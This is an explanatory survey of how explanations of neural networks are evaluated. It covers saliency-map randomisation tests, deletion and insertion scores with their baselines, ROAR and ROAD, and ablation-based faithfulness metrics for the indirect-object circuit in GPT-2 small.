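Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. Their Smooth version reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so by this measure noise explains a small part of the differences.

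Averaging can reveal a stable pattern underneath noise, but if a map is only noise centred on zero, the averages for the two networks will still be unrelated. The Smooth version is also slower and requires choosing the noise level and the number of copies. Hedström and colleagues concede that noise is arguably a property of the method, so removing it may mean testing different maps from the ones people will use.

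The Efficient version compares only the original network with a fully randomised one, which removes the question of layer order. It also replaces the similarity measure with entropy. The software sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes

ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in ξ after randomisation. If 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, ξ is 0.33. If the random network's map divides them equally between the two bins, ξ is 0.69, a rise of 113%. Pure noise has high entropy both before and after, so it shows little or no rise. Random maps did score lower than in the original test, but they did not always come last. In some settings they narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

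This repair introduces a new problem, because binning the scores discards the pixels' positions. If a map highlights a dog for the trained network and an equally large part of the sofa for the random one, with the same scores, the entropy doesn't change. The original test would detect that the highlighted region had moved.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version is, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a test stays stable under slight changes and responds to disruptive ones. In each of 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, at least one new version scored higher than the original. But the average scores were close, at 0.65 for Efficient, 0.62 for Smooth and 0.61 for the original. The ranking of explanation methods also differed greatly between the Efficient and original versions, with guided backpropagation moving above the gradient and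 SmoothGrad.

### What passing and failing mean

Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the 2018 test, but recommend using it only to check whether randomising the weights changes a map at all. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tried, including guided backpropagation, passes the test when it is used this way.

If a map stays the same whatever the weights are, it cannot explain what those weights do. It can only reflect the input and perhaps the network's architecture. A high similarity score between maps from the trained and randomized networks is weaker evidence than an unchanged map, because it could also come from zeros that both maps share, from trained layers left in place, or from a task in which both networks respond to the same object.

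A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the photograph with the output would pass, because its map would change completely after any randomisation or retraining, but the map would explain nothing. A gradient map with all its signs reversed would get the same similarity scores as the correct one, even though it would show all the evidence for a class as evidence against it. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient.

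### Recent uses, including on transformers

Many papers still use the test as a quick check on a new method, some more carefully than others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Researchers now also use random networks as controls for sparse autoencoders.

*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the linear layers in the attention blocks of DeiT-small from the top down, and concludes from visual inspection that this destroys the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures similarity with the absolute values of the Pearson and rank correlations, and finds more similarity with Pearson.

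*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers, using 32 pet photographs and one seed. It adds a second test that shuffles the input's pixels, which a method passes if its map changes. An edge detector would pass easily because its output depends entirely on the pixels, so this test cannot replace the one with shuffled labels.

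Cosine similarity can make an explanation appear to fail a randomisation test even when other measures show that its map changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a small vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary by about 20% around the same positive average, their cosine similarity is about 0.96.

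There is also no agreed threshold for passing this test. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports that, for a steering network, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to 0.44 partway through the cascade, then ended at 0.56 when all the weights were random. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights and attributes the remaining similarity to the input. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.56 after full randomisation is also a reason for caution. For another network in the study, the randomised maps were almost constant, so the rank correlation was undefined.

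*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind explanation maps rather than the maps themselves. It describes gradients and some LRP rules as games in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input, so each map summarises a distribution over routes. Under cascading randomisation, the distance between these distributions separates trained from random networks even when the maps look alike. This could help researchers find where a method loses information about the weights, but someone who sees only the finished map still couldn't tell the two networks apart.

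## Scoring explanations by deleting and inserting pixels

Randomising the weights can show that a map ignores the network, but it can't be used to rank the maps that pass this test. To compare methods, researchers usually remove or add pixels in the order of a map's scores and track the network's output. This requires no labelled objects or human judges, but something has to replace the missing pixels, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best.

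### Two curves and their areas

Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two most popular tests. For deletion, they set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the output depends on the pixels the map ranks highest, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph and restore the pixels in the same order. An early rise gives a large area, which is better.

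These are invented curves for two maps of one photograph:

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

Map A wins both tests. Real curves can cross, in which case the winner depends on how many pixels the researchers delete or insert. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compared Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP this way. Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but then its curve levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which did not affect occlusion or LRP. The output may therefore drop quickly at first because removing a few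 scattered pixels disrupted the network, not because those pixels held the evidence.

### A linear model with two right answers

Even for a very simple model, the winner can depend on how we remove features. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 1.3 at the input (0.1, 1). The table compares two ways of removing one feature. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

| Replacement rule | Change in output for x₁ | Change in output for x₂ |
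|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Add noise (average) | +1.5 | +0.5 |

With zeros, x₂ matters more, which agrees with gradient × input (scores of 0.3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂). With noise, x₁ matters more, which agrees with the plain gradient (3 and 1). Both maps describe the model correctly. Gradient × input measures each feature's contribution compared with zero, and the plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds when a feature changes.

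In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generalise this to all linear models. If removal means setting features to zero, they prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score, because all four rank features by weight times value. If removal means adding noise between 0 and 1, they state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best, because both rank features by weight. They extend both results to insertion.

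The result for zeros holds, although the printed proof drops a minus sign. The result for noise does not hold as stated, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, while lower outputs give better deletion scores. In the example, adding noise to x₁ first gives average outputs of 2.8 and then 3.3, for a total of 6.1. Starting with x₂, the feature with the smaller weight, gives 1.8 and then 3.3, for a total of 5.1, and so gets the better score. Subtracting the noise makes the proposition correct. In the example, using the size of each change and ignoring its direction also works.

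The propositions also do not match the paper's experiments, where the noise baselines replace pixels instead of adding noise to them, according to the appendix. Replacing x₁ with noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by +1.2, and replacing x₂ changes it by −0.5, so deletion again favours x₂. This rule ranks features in the same order as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0.5. The general point still holds, because different replacement rules do favour different maps, but the propositions cannot explain the experimental results for noise.

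### Eleven baselines for one test

Picard and colleagues' main experiment used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, repeating the scoring with each of eleven baselines. These included zeros, the average or median colour of the dataset, random colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They also tested a vision transformer with nine of the baselines. In total, they scored more than 20,000 explanations.

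In the deletion test, the ranking of methods changed with the baseline on both networks. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. A baseline can also favour a method by accident. Sturmfels and colleagues had found that Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline did well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

The study used the default settings of the Xplique library for every method, so other settings might change the rankings as well.

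Insertion gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50 and somewhat less steady ones on the transformer. Picard and colleagues nevertheless argue that deletion is the better test. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

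The invented curves show why this can happen. About 57% of map A's deletion area comes from images with no more than a quarter of the photograph missing, because its curve drops early. Only about 19% comes from images with at least half of the photograph missing, compared with about 36% of its insertion area. A good map's insertion score therefore depends more on images that are mostly baseline than its deletion score does.

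Picard and colleagues think insertion rankings are steady because the test favors whichever map gets the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline. This is plausible, but the 80% figure depends on the cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar images, which the main text does not give. A high share of unfamiliar images also makes it hard to say what the ranking measures, though it doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

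*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion because it stays closer to the real image. It also found that the two tests favour different kinds of map. With maps computed on finer grids, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion removes the most important pixels quickly when the map is sharp, while insertion restores more of the secondary evidence when the map is more spread out, which helps when the rest of the image is black. A map's resolution can therefore affect its scores independently of its faithfulness.

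### Removing information and staying realistic

A good baseline for deletion should remove the information in a region without making the image unlike the training data. Otherwise, an important pixel can look unimportant because some of its information remains, or the output may fall because the image is unusual. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random scores in its deletion tests to show that deleting isolated pixels can lower the output even when they are chosen at random.

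Picard and colleagues measured how much information each baseline removed by how far the logits fell, and how realistic the altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image. Among the fixed baselines, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

An image made entirely of baseline, such as a black or scrambled image, may look empty to a person but can still carry information for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave such images to a ResNet50, it confidently assigned a class to most of them.

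Colours that blend in have the opposite weakness of hiding too little from the classifier. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring image segments to hide them. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less than using one colour for all of them, whichever colour that was. The problem grew with the number of segments, because smaller segments are more uniform, so their average colour is closer to the original.

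A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content instead, which is called inpainting. Picard and colleagues object to this method with an example based on a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose the network relies on the snow in a photograph of a husky, and the map correctly highlights that snow. Deletion removes the snow first, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The output hardly changes, so the correct map gets a poor score. If the map had highlighted the dog, the inpainting model would have replaced the dog with snow, adding to the evidence that the network uses.

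In another example, they inpainted a photograph after removing two very different sets of pixels, one of them random. The reconstructions had nearly the same content, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

The husky example is a strong objection to using inpainting as a general-purpose baseline, but inpainting can still show what a region adds when the network already has everything around it. If half of the snow is enough to predict the other half, removing one half removes little information.

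Picard and colleagues propose a baseline made for each network. They search for an image that brings all the activations just before the final layer to zero, so that the logits contain only that layer's constants:

φ* = argmin ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

Here f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and F⁻¹ turns a set of frequencies into an image. The strength r of each frequency stays at the dataset's average, and the search changes only the phases φ, which control how the frequencies line up. This is feature visualisation, except that the goal is an image that activates nothing.

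In their tests, this baseline removed information more efficiently than the fixed ones while staying closer to the training data. It has several limits:

- The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- The activations are zero only for the complete baseline image. Half a photograph joined to half a baseline has new edges, and the network may respond to them.
- Each network gets a different baseline, so it is harder to compare deletion scores between networks.

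The evidence also concerns only the trade-off. To test whether the new baseline ranks methods more accurately, researchers would need networks for which they already know what determines the output, such as those with planted triggers.

### Retraining after removal

An older remedy for strange images is to train the network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as remove and retrain, or ROAR. Researchers compute a map for every training and test image and remove the same share of top-scoring pixels from each. They then train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method scores. The paper trains five networks for each method and removal level, so testing one method at five levels takes 25 training runs.

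Retraining the network on images with pixels removed means that it is no longer tested on a kind of input it never saw in training. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, which was exactly when the informative ones began to be removed. But the retrained network can also learn from features that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one.

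In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) left ROAR out of their comparison because, they argue, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, while attribution maps should show which pixels a particular network uses.

The retrained network can also use the holes themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels give it extra clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much this can matter. Write C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels, x′ for the altered image and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

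I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, for example when every removed pixel is set to a colour that no other pixel has.

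Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes those pixels and leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The retrained network can use the hole's position to reach 100% accuracy even though the objects are gone, so ROAR gives the good map the worst possible score.

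Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect by filling each removed pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. They found that this made rankings more consistent whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. It also made retraining unnecessary, which cut computation by up to 99%. However, filling in pixels from their neighbours leaves some of the removed information in place, so the trade-off that Picard and colleagues describe applies to ROAD too.

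### Blurred maps score better

The smoothness of the mask also affects the score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better on ROAR than its own method. The researchers suspected smoothness was the reason, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more thoroughly. They blurred finished maps, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby, and ran ROAR and ROAD again. Neither step uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Of 81 comparisons across three datasets, the processed maps scored better in 74 to 76 under ROAR and 76 to 78 under ROAD, though some of the improvements were small. The results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

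Blurring can still make existing information easier to use, as it did in Rao and colleagues' localisation test. A better score after blurring is therefore not proof that the benchmark is at fault. A second experiment is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds, then retrained the network:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
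|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither choice uses the network. Yet the rectangle would score far better on ROAR, because a classifier can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours but can't recover a missing wing. A method that produces compact blobs gets part of this advantage whether or not the blobs are in the right place.

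Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a worse explanation gets a better ROAR score. The label equals the first of two pixels, and the original map correctly shows which pixel a network uses. Changing every map to pick the first pixel destroys all information about the network, but it improves the score because the removed pixel is then always the one that equals the label.

### Subtracting one score from the other

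In 2024, Stefan Blücher, Johanna Vielhaben and Nils Strodthoff proposed a simpler repair, the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. If a baseline raises both scores by 0.1, the difference stays the same, so the subtraction removes part of the baseline's influence. According to Picard and colleagues, rankings of six methods became more stable in the original study.

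Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods, ten baselines and 14,000 explanations, and the rankings still depended on the baseline. In the main text they write that the earlier finding does not hold entirely, but in the appendix they call the combined score "as unstable as Deletion and Insertion". They suggest that the original results looked more stable because that study used only baselines that remove little information.

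Subtraction cancels a shift that affects all maps equally, but it cannot fix cases where the baseline changes which feature matters more, as in the linear model. With zeros, the combined score is 2.0 for the order x₂, x₁ and 0.6 for x₁, x₂. With subtracted noise, the scores are 1.0 and 3.0, respectively.

### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

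α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings for every image give 1, and random rankings give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, using one small network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, partly because the edge detector usually came last. Without the edge detector, the same score had an alpha of 0.37. When they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, alpha fell to 0.13.

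A low alpha does not necessarily mean the score is faulty. If one method really is more faithful for frogs and another for ships, a perfect score would also rank them differently from image to image. Either way, a method's average rank is a poor guide to which method's map to trust for a new image. The averages had very narrow confidence intervals because there were so many images, so a results table would not have shown the problem.

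Other results are harder to attribute to real differences between images. The ranking of methods depended on whether Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with average or random colours, and it roughly reversed when they removed the least important pixels first. In that test, a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. The edge detector was among the best and beat methods that use the network, even though it never uses the network itself. It gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little that the network needs.

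Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most of their metrics correlated only weakly with one another. Agreement between images was also low for most metrics, and no metric was the most consistent on every dataset.

The results also varied by dataset. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are closely related methods, but DeepSHAP needs much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images for most metrics. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that people should test methods on their own data rather than rely on a published ranking.

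One result from Gevaert and colleagues seems to contradict Picard and colleagues. Gevaert's group scored maps on ImageNet, replacing pixels with average colour, blur or random values. Correlations between versions of the same metric were fairly high, from 0.54 to 0.92 overall and from 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion with the most important pixels first. The group therefore considers the versions largely redundant.

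The two studies measured different things, however. Gevaert and colleagues computed each correlation across images for one method and then averaged over methods. These correlations can be high even when the ranking of the methods reverses. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.2 and 0.4 on two images with black pixels, and 0.3 and 0.5 with noise. Method B has 0.3 and 0.5 with black, and 0.2 and 0.4 with noise. The correlation is perfect for each method because the second image always scores higher, but A has the lower, and therefore better, score on both images with black, while B does with noise.

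Gevaert and colleagues also removed at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests, to keep images from becoming too strange, while Picard and colleagues replaced the whole image. Stopping early probably reduces the baseline's influence, but it tests only the highest-ranked pixels in each map.

### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that disagreement between reasonable tests of faithfulness is to be expected. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of scores leaves that claim unspecified.

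They illustrate this with a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations using three published criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the change in output when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the two highest-scoring features remain. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those two are removed.

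| Scores of the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three criteria. Even the one that exactly predicts the effect of changing any single feature scores worst on the other two, because features can interact.

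Shanklin and colleagues describe any such criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For insertion, the altered inputs are the partly restored photographs, a high class score counts in favour, and the area under the score curve combines the scores as a weighted average. They say users should justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. Their framework excludes ROAR because it changes the model.

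They try this on the notices that American lenders must send when refusing credit, using a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, which is a fairly good reason to use an applicant who barely qualified as the baseline. Official guidance on the notices gives a similar example.

It does not settle how to treat features that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the balances would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. Shanklin and colleagues find arguments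 on both sides and leave the question open. They also leave the other two choices, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine results, for future work.

The proposal works well on the linear model, where the two tests rank the inputs differently because they answer different questions. Replacing inputs with zeros shows what produced the output of 1.3 compared with an input of zeros, and by this test x₂ matters more. If the question is which measurement error would affect the output most, adding noise is the right test, and it ranks x₁ higher.

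If the developers of the husky classifier plan to use it in summer, they want to know what happens without snow, so they should replace the snow with grass or bare ground rather than use an inpainting model that restores it. If their users see only the top 10% of each map, there is little reason to average over every share of pixels from 0% to 100%, as the usual area under the curve does.

But the purpose doesn't determine which picture of grass to use, or how to stop the network from reacting to the edges of the pasted region. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement may be partly a matter of purpose and partly one of measurement error. For images, this choice reversed Picard and colleagues' rankings, so the framework is least helpful for the choice that causes the most disagreement.

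It also offers little to researchers who present a new heat-map method for general use, because they have no particular purpose to appeal to. Since several choices may be defensible, a researcher could compute all the scores first and then justify the choice that gives the most flattering one. Fixing the criterion before computing any scores would prevent this. For a general-purpose method, reporting the ranking under several baselines would at least show readers whether the method wins under only one of them.

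## Measuring a circuit in GPT-2 by ablation

Researchers can also delete parts of the network itself. To test a circuit, they overwrite the activations of the components outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. For the best-known circuit in a language model, different reasonable ways of running this test give scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each head computes its own weighted average over the tokens so far, while the MLP processes each token separately. All heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total for each token, and later components take that total as input. The final total determines the logits for the next token.

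### The indirect-object task

A reader would complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This logit difference averaged 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

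They attribute most of this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name mover heads, which then give less weight to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit also contains two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they read, and eight backup heads, which start copying the correct name only when the ordinary name movers are missing.

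The basic tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with a different name, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored clean one.

If the original answer returns in the third run, the replaced activation carries information that the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which limits the change to chosen paths through the network. They started at the logits and worked backwards.

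### Where the 87% comes from

To score the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over prompts that had the same template but three different names, such as "Gary", "Nora" and "Naomi". Ordinary task prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have removed too little, leaving the information that a name was repeated.

With these replacements, the average logit difference was within 0.46 (13%) of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

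This score is for the 26 heads together with all the MLPs, which the researchers left untouched. Removing every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

A high score also doesn't identify the better circuit. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, a score of about 97%. But it leaves out the model's ability to compensate for missing name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

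They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compare the results. For most choices of heads, the results were close. A search for the worst choice found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56, where a larger gap means a less complete circuit. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this search.

### Six choices in one test

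In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break an ablation test of a circuit into six choices. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads |
| Component | node, edge or branch | nodes |
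| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean or resampled | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit leaves out | specific positions |
| Direction | remove clean activations or restore them | remove |
| Set | the circuit or everything else | everything else |

A node is a component's whole output. An edge is that output as one later component receives it, so researchers can replace it there and leave it intact everywhere else. A branch is a complete route from input to output, and there are so many that testing them is often impractical.

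The replacement value determines which information disappears. Suppose that a head's output is a single number, 5 on average, which tells later layers that a name comes next. The head adds 2 if the name is "Mary" and subtracts 2 if it is "John". For a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the output is 7:

| Replacement | New output | What later layers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing |
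| Mean | 5 | a name comes next |
| Resampled from a "John" prompt | 3 | a name comes next, and it is "John" |

Mean ablation removes the evidence for "Mary", while resampling can replace it with evidence for another name. Miller and colleagues saw this difference when they tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33% with mean ablation, as expected from guessing, but 0% with resampling, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete who plays a different sport.

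### Above 100% and below 0%

For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues use this score:

100 × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

A score below 0% means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means that the circuit ranks the right name higher by a larger difference than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce the difference. If the heads in a circuit contribute 4 and the heads outside it contribute −1, the full model has a difference of 3 and the circuit scores 133%.

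They started from the original test and changed one choice at a time:

- Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only where the circuit leaves them out, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The researchers worry most about the combination of edges and specific positions, because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in those terms. The median score for that combination was well over 100%. The edge test also blocks connections between circuit heads that the node test leaves open, so the higher score suggests that those connections normally suppress the correct answer.

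Smaller details also affected the score. The averages in the original test came from about seven three-name prompts per template, and the score rose steadily when Miller and colleagues used more prompts. Prompts that mention the correct name second, like the one about flowers, gave different scores from those that mention it first.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the results from many prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2.

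| | First prompt | Second prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 1 | mean 2.5 |
| Circuit | 2 | 2 | mean 2 |
| Score | 50% | 200% | ratio of means 80%, mean of ratios 125% |

The circuit is wrong by half on one prompt and by a factor of two on the other, but these errors don't show up in the ratio of means. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues took the mean of the ratios instead and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

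Scores varied enormously between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half could span 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a number close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, although the two differ by only 1.99. They found that the worst relative scores tended to come from prompts where the full model showed a weak effect. But the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the effect was strong. This held even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt.

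Their explanation works well for the outliers but is less convincing for the middle half of the prompts, because a few tiny denominators hardly affect that range. Reporting the absolute gap for each prompt alongside the percentage would help show how much of the variation comes from small denominators.

### A compiled model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program instead of learned in training. One reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

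One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head. The program uses it only to tell the head the position of each token. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- With resampling, the replacement comes from another string. Position 3 is still position 3, so the head gets what it needs and the edge can be left out of the circuit.
- With zero ablation, the position information disappears and the output goes wrong, so the circuit has to include the edge.

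Both circuits are correct, because they answer different questions. The mismatch had affected an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits, by Conmy and colleagues. The methods used or approximated resampling, but the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the key for resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. (They had also changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes.)

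The same reasoning applies to GPT-2. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation assumes the model already predicts a name and tests how it picks which one.

### Noise or another name

In activation patching, researchers similarly have to choose how to corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two common options. One adds strong random noise to the embedding of a key token. The other, token replacement, swaps the token for a similar one. In the sentence about flowers, for example, it changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

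Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism itself. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, they do the same with the names' roles swapped. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads then recovers only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after token replacement. The noisy embeddings are probably out-of-distribution for the model, much as a grey square is for an image classifier.

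The choice can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, patching MLPs with noise suggests that the middle layers matter most for recalling facts such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. With token replacement, the peak in those layers was only one-fifth to one-half as high. In some arithmetic tasks, though, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, but the choice of token still matters. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first two names found all three with almost every technique. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. For example, swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a prompt about political leaders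 can't reveal components that detect that the answer should be a country.
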